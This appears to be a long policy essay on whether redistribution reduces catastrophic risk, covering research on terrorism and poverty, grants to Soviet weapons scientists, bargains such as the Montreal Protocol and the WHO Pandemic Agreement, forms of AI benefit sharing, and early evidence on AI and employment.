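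Better-off people might also fight on behalf of their poor compatriots, an idea that Krueger and Malečková call a Robin Hood model of terrorism. To test it, they counted international attacks by people from each of 148 countries between 1997 and 2002. Allowing for population, the poorest quarter of countries produced about twice as many attacks as the richest quarter. The gap disappeared once they also allowed for civil liberties. Among countries with similar incomes, those with strong civil liberties produced about a fifth as many attacks as those with weak ones. Krueger and Malečková suggest that terrorism resembles a violent form of political engagement, which would explain why it attracts educated people. They describe their data as sketchy and warn that the lack of a correlation doesn't rule out a causal link.

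Poverty could still contribute indirectly. Krueger and Malečková note that poorer countries have more civil wars, and that wars in Lebanon, Afghanistan and Sudan gave international terrorists a place to operate. In the formula, such wars lower b, because a government that doesn't control its territory can't stop many plots. But terrorists have also come from many peaceful countries.

### Inequality, discrimination and exclusion

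People may resent being worse off than others more than they resent being poor. The political scientist Ted Gurr argued that people are more likely to turn to violence when they get less than they think they should have, a gap he called "relative deprivation". On this theory, inequality could lead to violence even in a country where nobody goes hungry.

Studies disagree about whether inequality leads to terrorism. Piazza examined terrorism in 96 countries from 1986 to 2002 and found no significant link with poverty, malnutrition, inequality, unemployment or slow economic growth. Only three of the ten countries with the most attacks (Yemen, Angola and Pakistan) had a low level of development, and France was tenth. Larger populations, ethnic and religious diversity, state repression and, above all, the structure of party politics were better predictors of terrorism.

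Krieger and Meierrieks (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Income inequality, redistribution and domestic terrorism*, which used data on 113 countries between 1984 and 2012. More unequal countries had more domestic terrorism, partly because they also had more corruption and other institutional failures. Countries that redistributed more had less terrorism, partly because their institutions were better. The two studies may differ because Piazza was trying to explain interstate terrorism, and resentment of one's own elite seems more likely to lead to attacks at home.

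Krieger and Meierrieks checked for reverse causation by using instrumental variables, which are outside influences on inequality that shouldn't affect terrorism in any other way. Such influences are difficult to find for something as broad as inequality, but their result is still the best evidence that general redistribution might reduce the number of people willing to attack.

The evidence on discrimination is more consistent. *Poverty, Minority Economic Discrimination, and Domestic Terrorism* (Piazza, 2011) found that countries where minorities faced economic discrimination were significantly more likely to suffer domestic terrorist attacks than countries where they did not. Discrimination was also a strong predictor compared with a country's general level of development.

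Political exclusion may matter even more. Peace Science Digest's *Minority Groups, Political Exclusion and Terrorism* summarises a 2016 study by Choi and Piazza, which found that the share of people whom governments excluded from power because of their ethnicity predicted terrorism better than economic discrimination did. A government could reduce this exclusion by changing its election laws or hiring rules, which might cost little and would transfer hardly any income.

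Some attackers have grievances that neither global institutional reform nor wealth redistribution would address. *The Determinants of Domestic Right-Wing Terrorism in the USA* (Piazza, 2015) compared American states from 1970 to 2011. Rising abortion rates, more women in paid work and a Democratic president predicted right-wing attacks, but poverty and the loss of manufacturing jobs did not.

### Why catastrophic attackers may be different

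All these studies count attacks with guns and ordinary bombs. Most militants want something that a global catastrophe would put out of reach, such as independence for their region or a change of government. Jones describes Emile Torres's typology of people who would destroy the world if they could. Its categories, none of which depends on being poor, include apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists, people with misguided moral beliefs, and "idiosyncratic actors" such as rampage shooters.

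The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most terrorist groups to building weapons of mass destruction. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the work on sarin, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Seiichi Endo, who worked on biological weapons, had been a graduate student in virology. One of the men who released the gas, Ikuo Hayashi, was a heart surgeon.

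These men lived in one of the richest countries in the world and gave up promising careers to join the movement, which probably had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A higher income would not have given them anything they lacked, and it is hard to see how more redistribution in Japan would have changed their minds.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but they used a nearly harmless vaccine strain. The group had money, trained staff and the will to kill, but limited skill in growing and spreading germs, which probably saved many lives. A catastrophic attack therefore requires an unusual combination of motive and ability, and people with advanced scientific training are seldom poor.

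A secure job does not guarantee that someone won't misuse dangerous technology either. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Ivins died before a trial, and a scientific panel later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trained scientist with a government salary and access to anthrax through his work.

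With present technology, findings about militants in general are an unreliable guide to the few people who could cause a catastrophe. However, a few cases can't establish how often poverty is a factor, and the attackers might be different if a future weapon could be used by untrained people.

### Payments to former Soviet weapons scientists

The best direct evidence for transfers concerns people who already had the necessary skills. *Science in the New Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. Some weapons scientists became desperate. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in the same publication, describes how Igor Domaradskij, who had helped run a biological weapons institute at Obolensk, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. The following year he made a similar offer to the president of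 Kalmykia, a region of Russia, but reportedly received no answer.

Western governments responded by paying such scientists to do civilian research. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) assessed whether the grants made scientists less willing to work for states that wanted weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists, half of whom had received Western grants. About a fifth of all respondents said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

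The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12% of grant recipients would consider such a move, compared with 25% of scientists who had never applied for a grant or had applied unsuccessfully. With half the sample in each group, these figures would average 18.5%, a little below the 21% that the summary reports for everyone, so they are probably approximate. If the grants caused the whole difference, they roughly halved the share of recipients who would consider moving.

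The grants may have had a smaller effect than that, because they were not assigned at random. Western funders may have chosen scientists who spoke good English, already had colleagues in Europe or America, and would have been reluctant to move to North Korea even without a grant. The survey also left out the institutes of the atomic energy ministry, which refused access. A State Department programme funded the survey to evaluate its own grants.

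Ball and Gerber reported in a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in rogue states. If lack of money were the whole problem, Russian grants should have helped too, unless they were too small to matter. Western grants may have worked partly by giving scientists foreign colleagues and a reputation to protect. If so, their effect supports cooperation between laboratories as much as transfers of wealth.

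Scientists who consider a job abroad may also never take one. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders or handymen. Poverty seems rarely to have led to misuse, even among people with dangerous knowledge and a sudden need for money. The few cases could still have mattered a great deal, and the evidence is incomplete. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking such weapons.

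Some of the Western money went to people it was not intended for. Congressional auditors found that many of the scientists paid by a US Department of Energy programme were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons (Digges 2008). The programme had helped Russia and Ukraine train new specialists, which could increase N. Grants to individuals also could not prevent institutions from selling their expertise. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that the concern had shifted from emigration to the training of foreign specialists. In 1998, for example, the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

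### When more people gain the means

Redistribution and development can also make more people capable of an attack. As a poor country becomes richer, it builds universities and hospitals, and some of its new biologists will know how to grow a dangerous virus. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose work Jones discusses, predicted that thousands or even millions of people might one day be able to make biological weapons, partly because the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and farming.

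Research on ordinary terrorism gives some support to this worry. Jetter, Mahmood and Stadelmann (2021), in *Income and Terrorism*, compared income with the number of attacks in 1,527 regions of 75 countries between 1970 and 2014. Their model has the form

log(expected attacks) = β₁·ln(y) + β₂·(ln(y))² + other influences

where y is income per person. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, attacks rise with income up to y* = e^(−β₁/(2β₂)) and then fall. Jetter and colleagues put this peak at about $12,800 a year, in 2005 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living. About 63% of their observations were below it. The pattern held for domestic and international attacks, and for Islamist, left-wing, right-wing and separatist groups.

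Jetter and colleagues compared each region with itself over time, so lasting differences between regions cannot explain the curve. Changes in local government could explain it, however, and the data exclude Iraq and Afghanistan. They suggest that terrorist groups in very poor places lack money and skilled members, while rich places can afford effective policing. In the formula, N grows before b catches up. *Development, discrimination, and domestic terrorism* also finds a curved relationship, and argues that the early stages of development give excluded minorities new opportunities to organise.

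Reform can make people less willing to attack and still lead to more attacks if it also makes more people capable of them. Suppose a million people could make a dangerous pathogen, one in 100,000 of them wants to, and the authorities stop 60% of the attackers, so four succeed. If reform halves the willing share but triples the number of capable people, and the authorities still stop 60%, six succeed.

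| | Capable people | Willing share | Would-be attackers | Share stopped | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| After reform | 3 million | 1 in 200,000 | 15 | 60% | 6 |
| After reform, with better policing | 3 million | 1 in 200,000 | 15 | 73% | 4 |

The number of would-be attackers rises by half, from 10 to 15, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. The authorities would have to stop 11 of the 15 to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

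This example counts against redistribution only if redistribution is what triples the number of capable people. Cheaper equipment and better software might do so anyway. There would then be 30 would-be attackers without the reform, and 16.5 if the reform halved the willing share and added another 10% to the capable population. The case against redistribution therefore depends on how many people would gain the means because of the transfer, which varies with its form. Giving cash to poor farmers produces very few virologists, at least until their children grow up, and funding free doctorates in microbiology produces more.

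Income matters less for governments than for individuals. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea were all poor when they first tested nuclear weapons, whereas rich countries such as Japan and Germany have not built them. A determined government can concentrate a poor country's resources on one project, which an individual can't do. Direct transfers of technology, such as civilian nuclear aid, may therefore affect a state's capability more than general prosperity does.

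### Which kind of help would reduce the danger

Payments to specific groups have the best support when few people have the dangerous skill and governments can find them. Paying 10,000 weapons scientists $5,000 a year each would cost $50 million. Divided among Russia's roughly 148 million people in the early 1990s, the same money would have come to about 34 cents each. Even if the grants caused only a fraction of the difference that Ball and Gerber measured, they would probably have reduced this risk far more than a general transfer of the same size. The payments would need strict eligibility rules, since rewarding dangerous knowledge could encourage more people to acquire it.

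Reducing discrimination and political exclusion is a reasonable way to reduce domestic terrorism. It is likely to have a much smaller effect on catastrophic risk, because few of the people whose grievances it addresses could make a weapon of mass destruction or would want to use one. The case for general redistribution is weaker still. The evidence on whether it reduces terrorism is mixed, it would not have swayed Aum's chemists, and rising incomes in poor regions may initially bring more attacks. The link between poverty, grievance and misuse therefore doesn't support the claim that redistribution is necessary. It supports the weaker claim that redistribution helps, but mainly for narrowly targeted payments.

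Those payments would become much less useful if a technology spread widely. If three million people could make a pathogen, paying each of them $5,000 would cost $15 billion a year, and nearly all of it would go to people who would never have harmed anyone. Governments would also struggle to identify everyone with the skill, and some of the most dangerous people might, like Ivins, already have good salaries.

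## Transfers to poorer countries in return for safety

Rich countries can also pay other governments, rather than individual scientists, to make the world safer. They might do this out of generosity, but self-interest alone could be reason enough. Laboratories with poor safety in a poor country can endanger everyone, and a country that could develop a dangerous technology may refuse to hold back unless someone compensates it.

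### Paying for the weakest link

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how different countries' efforts combine. Based on his classification, the last column of the table shows who might need to be paid.

| Type of good | What determines how much the world gets | Example | Who may need payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most capable country | Deflecting an asteroid | Nobody |
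| Weakest link | The least capable country | Eradicating smallpox | Countries that can't do their part |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting carbon emissions | Countries that could do more but can't afford to |
| Mutual restraint | Whether every capable country holds back | Not testing nuclear weapons | Countries that lose by holding back |
| Coordination | Whether countries choose the same rule | Technical standards | Usually nobody |

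For a weakest-link good, every country gets the same amount, Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ), where qᵢ is the effort of country i. A rich country that already does its part gains nothing by doing more at home. To increase Q, it has to raise the lowest q, which may belong to a country on another continent.

Smallpox eradication is the classic case of rich countries paying for safety by funding poorer ones. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions, although it had been free of the disease for two decades. It could stop these permanently only when the virus had disappeared from the poorest countries too. The final eradication campaign cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly a third. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

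A rich country can gain by helping to pay for disease surveillance in a poorer one. Suppose better laboratories in a poor country would cost $500 million a year but be worth only $100 million a year to that country, so it doesn't build them. Suppose they would also cut the yearly chance of a pandemic from 2% to 1.9%, and that a pandemic would cost a rich country $1 trillion. The laboratories are then worth $1 billion a year to the rich country. If it pays $400 million a year towards them and the poor country pays the rest, the rich country gains $600 million a year.

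During the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, said that a pathogen that is a threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere, according to Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026).

Surveillance is not a pure weakest-link good, because a neighbouring country may catch an outbreak that the country where it began missed. The argument for transfers is also weaker for engineered pathogens. An attacker could release one in London, and laboratories in Congo would help to contain it but not to detect it first. Even for natural outbreaks, the argument supports paying for laboratories and clinics, which would hardly change the income gap between Britain and Congo.

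### The price of restraint

A country asked to give up a technology will compare the payment, T, with what it loses by restraint, L. This loss is the value of the technology to that country minus whatever it gains from the extra safety. The other countries will compare T with B, the benefit they get from its restraint. A bargain is possible only if

L ≤ T ≤ B

If the country thinks the others will keep their promise with only probability p, it needs pT ≥ L. With a loss of $10 billion and an 80% chance of payment, it would need a promise of at least $12.5 billion. Poor countries have reason to doubt such promises. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

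A country that is paid in full at the start can later resume the programme it agreed to stop, while one that must wait until the end may never be paid. Instalments reduce both risks but don't remove them. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, and North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years. By 2002 the reactors were far behind schedule, and the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The deal then collapsed, and each side blamed the other.

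Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to stop. Under the carbon market created by the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, some Russian chemical plants could earn credits by destroying waste gases, so they produced more of them. A government might similarly start a dangerous project to be paid for ending it.

### The Multilateral Fund

The most successful bargain of this kind protects the ozone layer. When countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, China and India stayed out. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, were more expensive. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching, which is close to L. They also gave those countries about ten more years to comply.

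The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered.

It is hard to tell how much the payments contributed to this success, because the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If those restrictions would cost a country P, they reduce the payment needed to persuade it to join from L to L − P. The problem was also unusually easy to solve, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and good substitutes soon became available.

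Payment does not guarantee compliance. China accepted money to close its CFC plants, but emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again around 2013, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped to locate the source, and emissions had fallen by 2019. Air monitoring cannot detect a secret AI project or a pathogen stored in a freezer.

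### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

Poor countries sometimes have something that rich countries need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO, complaining that foreign companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO members agreed on a compromise in 2011. Companies that use the WHO's influenza network now contribute a total of $28 million a year, and vaccine makers promise the WHO a share of their output in a pandemic.

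The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other diseases. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers would share the resulting products. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly describes the Nagoya Protocol, an earlier treaty on genetic resources, as roughly a payment for them.

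Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) explains that participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to about 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, and the WHO would distribute these according to risk and need. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. If they made a billion vaccine doses in the first few months, the WHO would receive about 200 million, enough for one dose each for 3% of people in low- and middle-income countries. That could protect many doctors and nurses, but most people would still have to wait.

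None of this is in force, because countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt an annex containing the detailed terms. Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that they extended the talks by a year. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026). Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* lists further rounds in January, February and March.

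One dispute is over who controls the samples and data. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes the African countries' proposal, in which states or regions would keep control. A company would need one contract with the country or region for access and another with the WHO for sharing benefits. The European Union's proposal also includes binding contracts, Buder notes, but differs on where samples and data would be kept and when a company's duty to share would begin.

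Negotiators also disagree about how much to settle in advance. More than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Alternatively, the annex could set only minimum requirements and leave the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential".

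These details determine whether the bargain satisfies pT ≥ L. A country that reports a new virus may immediately lose trade and tourism, and in return it gets a promise of vaccines that don't exist yet. During COVID-19 several governments restricted vaccine exports, so the promise needs to be hard to break. The United States, a major vaccine producer, left the WHO in January 2026. An American company could still sign a contract with the WHO, but the US government might stop it from exporting the doses.

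### Whether fairness makes agreements work better

At the November talks, Indonesia spoke for a group of countries that wants stronger sharing rules and said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Jones would regard this as a practical problem as well as a moral one. She argues that the countries that suffer most from a danger will raise fairness in any negotiation, so governments that try to leave it out will lose time and trust.

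Jones draws her evidence from climate change. Between 1751 and 2017 the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, and the European Union and Britain produced another 22%. India, Africa and South America produced about 3% each. From the start of international talks, the United States and some other governments wanted all countries to cut emissions but did not offer poorer ones money or technology to help. Poorer countries refused because they needed to develop, and Jones traces thirty years of disagreement to this dispute. Many of them now make part of their pledges under the Paris Agreement conditional on foreign support.

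Some of that support could take forms other than aid. By 2018 developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their public revenue on debt repayments, so creditors could cancel debts in return for climate measures. Jones also discusses proposals to waive patents on clean energy technology.

The climate talks also provide evidence against a simple version of her argument, because they show that a bargain has to be acceptable to the countries that pay for it as well as to those that receive the money. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries only, which many poorer countries considered fair. But the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

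Climate change may also be a poor guide to other dangers. Almost every country emits carbon dioxide, so large developing countries can undermine an agreement by refusing to join, but very few countries can build the most advanced AI systems. Jones herself says that researchers have yet to work out how justice relates to nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI.

### Civilian nuclear technology as a reward

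The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the oldest large bargain over a weapon of mass destruction. Article IV promised members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy in return for restraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, also helps members with projects such as cancer treatment and nuclear power. Its main fund for this work receives roughly €90 million a year.

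Suppliers of nuclear technology have often favoured allies and countries that could help them against a rival, rather than consistently rewarding restraint. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear exporters to exempt India from their rules, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons could reasonably doubt that they had gained much by doing so.

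The main objection to the bargain is that the reward may help countries build bombs. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether this was part of a wider pattern by studying more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 (*Spreading Temptation*, 2009). Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. He argues that the help gives a country trained scientists and useful equipment, which makes a weapons programme more tempting when a threat appears.

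Civilian nuclear help can appear to cause weapons programmes when it doesn't, because governments that already want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for reactors. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and half of those start a weapons programme with or without help. If 16 of the 20 sign civilian agreements, along with 40 of the other 80, then 8 of the 56 countries with agreements start a programme (14%), compared with 2 of the 44 without (5%). Civilian help would appear to triple the risk even though it had no effect. Fuhrmann tried to allow for other causes, but a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

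Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, found that sensitive help, such as bomb designs or plants for making weapons-grade material, made countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He doubted that ordinary civilian help had the same effect. But Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if they had received the Agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel.

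In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that a power programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, and that a country that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions.

Miller and Fuhrmann could both be partly right, since they measured different things. Training and research reactors may spread skills, while a power station that runs on foreign fuel makes its owner dependent on the supplier. If so, the safest reward is a service that the supplier can withdraw. The United Arab Emirates accepted roughly this bargain in 2009, when it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation. A South Korean company has since built four power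 reactors there.

### What sharing AI would spread

According to Dennis and colleagues, governments may share the benefits of AI to help poorer countries grow, to give those countries more control over their own technology, or to gain allies and support for international rules. These aims can conflict because a country with more control over its technology could train its own advanced systems, which a safety agreement might prohibit.

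Donors could share the proceeds of AI, use of AI systems, or the resources needed to develop them. These options differ in how much dangerous capability they spread and whether the donor can stop misuse later. In the table, model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the system.

| What the donor shares | What the recipient can do | What control the donor keeps | Dangerous capability spread |
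|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy anything, including AI chips | Can stop later payments | Little, and indirectly |
| Use of an AI service | Send requests to a system the provider runs | Can refuse requests or close the account | Little if safeguards work |
| Cloud computing | Train and run its own systems | Can check what the computers are doing and cut off access | Moderate |
| AI chips | Train and run its own systems at home | Little, unless the chips have built-in controls | High |
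| Model weights | Copy the system, change it and remove safeguards | None, because nobody can recall every copy | Highest if the system has dangerous abilities |

The ranking depends on which system is shared and how much money is given. Sharing the weights of a program that only translates crop advice poses almost no danger, whereas a billion dollars in cash could buy many chips.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing profits can reduce the risk of disaster more than sharing technology. A leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.2 at full enmity means an 80% chance of disaster. If each side promises to share its profits if it wins, and enmity falls to 0.5 because both mind losing less, the chance falls to 60%. If the leader instead shares technology, and this halves its lead to 0.1 as well as halving enmity, the chance stays at 80%. Dennis and colleagues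 cite other research warning that sharing technology can draw a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Sharing the use of AI is relatively cheap. In January 2025, moderate use of a leading system cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, so a subsidy could reach many people. But about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with digital infrastructure and AI applications for health, education and farming, which carry little risk.

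These safe forms of help may not lead to much restraint, however. A country with no prospect of building advanced AI loses almost nothing by promising not to, so paying for its promise adds little safety. A country that could build it might expect to lose hundreds of billions of dollars by making the same promise, far more than subsidised subscriptions are worth. Transfers would probably have the most effect on countries in between, which could host large data centres or start a national project but have not committed to either.

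The offer is also worth less if people can get the same thing for free. Dennis and colleagues note that most of the world could already download systems close to the most advanced ones. A donor can't use these systems as a reward because it can't withhold them from a country that refuses the deal.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data, training and models. The UN Secretary-General later suggested an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. Even the higher figure is only about 45 cents for each of the 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2027 a leading developer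 might spend $1 billion on computing for a single training run.

The UN fund is meant to reduce inequality in access to AI, and recipients would not have to give up a dangerous project to qualify. It could still help them regulate AI and defend themselves against misuse. In *Minding the AI Power Gap*, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023) think direct payments from rich countries to poor ones are politically unrealistic. They prefer an organisation like Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries and has helped immunise nearly 900 million children. They also regard attempts to contain AI as hopeless and favour open-source AI, which would remove the donor's control over misuse.

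In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue on moral grounds, independent of any bargain, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their reasons include human rights, the duty to do good, the unfairness of where people happen to be born, the shared history of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. They contrast Volvo, which let other companies use its three-point seat belt without charge, with a family of London surgeons who kept their invention of obstetric forceps secret for over a century.

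This argument fits awkwardly with transfers in return for safety, because if people are entitled to a technology's benefits, a rich country that withholds them until a government signs a treaty is bargaining with something it already owes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could accept conditions on dangerous uses, since they hold that human rights limit how people may use technology. They leave open how to deliver the benefits but mention releasing models as one possibility. If a system could help someone make a pathogen, a donor could meet much of people's claim to its benefits by offering medicines or a supervised service instead of releasing the model.

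### Whether a few capable states could agree alone

In early 2025 only the United States and China were clearly at the forefront of AI development. An agreement between them would need no payment to poorer countries, and perhaps no payment at all, since each could agree to restrain itself if the other did the same. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles on that basis in 1972. Scholefield and colleagues say that an AI safety treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, and discuss benefit sharing mainly as a way to attract other countries.

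Two countries could also use penalties. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would require members to restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet international standards. These restrictions would work like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol and would be cheap for countries that control the chips and the largest markets. Countries that make essential parts of those chips, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would have to cooperate, but they are rich and may care more about security guarantees than aid.

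In the 1970s, a small group of nuclear exporters agreed to limit sales of sensitive technology. They slowed the technology's spread but did not stop it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

An agreement among a few countries would also become less adequate as the technology became cheaper. If the cost of building a dangerous AI system halved every year, a system that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $1 million after ten years. Dozens of poorer countries and many companies and criminal groups could then afford one. The leading countries would still have had a decade to develop defences and negotiate with everyone else, which could be very valuable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes both an American-led partnership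 of allies and a wider treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Rich countries can't deal with the danger from pathogens among themselves in this way, even for a decade. A new virus can pass from animals to people almost anywhere, and the first country to detect it may be unable to afford to sequence it or have little reason to report it.

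## Sharing the income that advanced AI produces

Some proposals would share the income from AI with everyone, including people whose governments have no dangerous project to give up in return. Supporters fear that AI will otherwise make a few people so rich and powerful that whole countries become unstable.

### From lost jobs to lost political power

The fear is that AI systems will take over work people now do, so that more of a country's income goes to the owners of companies, chips and data centres, and less goes to wages. The government would then collect less of its revenue from workers and have less reason to care whether they are content. Meanwhile, the owners would use their wealth to influence laws, including tax laws, which would make the change hard to reverse.

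By December 2026 there was evidence that some young workers were losing out. It was still a forecast that AI would cause a large shift from wages to profits, or that a government would no longer need its workers' taxes. Rich people and companies already lobby governments, but nobody has seen how they would use the fortunes that AI might create.

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the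 others, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide displacement.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

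Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a US government survey and found no spike in unemployment. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for their first job. Their unemployment rate was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3% to 7.8% for summers since 2022. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider measure didn't rise significantly either.

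Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

The wider American labour market also showed little sign of mass displacement. According to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), employers added 861,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, partly because companies were building data centres, and economists expected unemployment of about 4.1% in November. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs attributed 208,000 job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026 to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

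Larger effects may still come. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman thinks the wave of layoffs is delayed. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. The managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context.

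Evidence that AI is moving income from workers to owners is thinner. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a Truthdig article critical of the AI industry, reports that workers' share of American income is at a historic low. But that share began to fall around 2000, long before ChatGPT. The article also describes three scenarios that the AI company Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public. In the most extreme one, output grows by 15% a year, nearly a fifth of knowledge workers have no job by 2030, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

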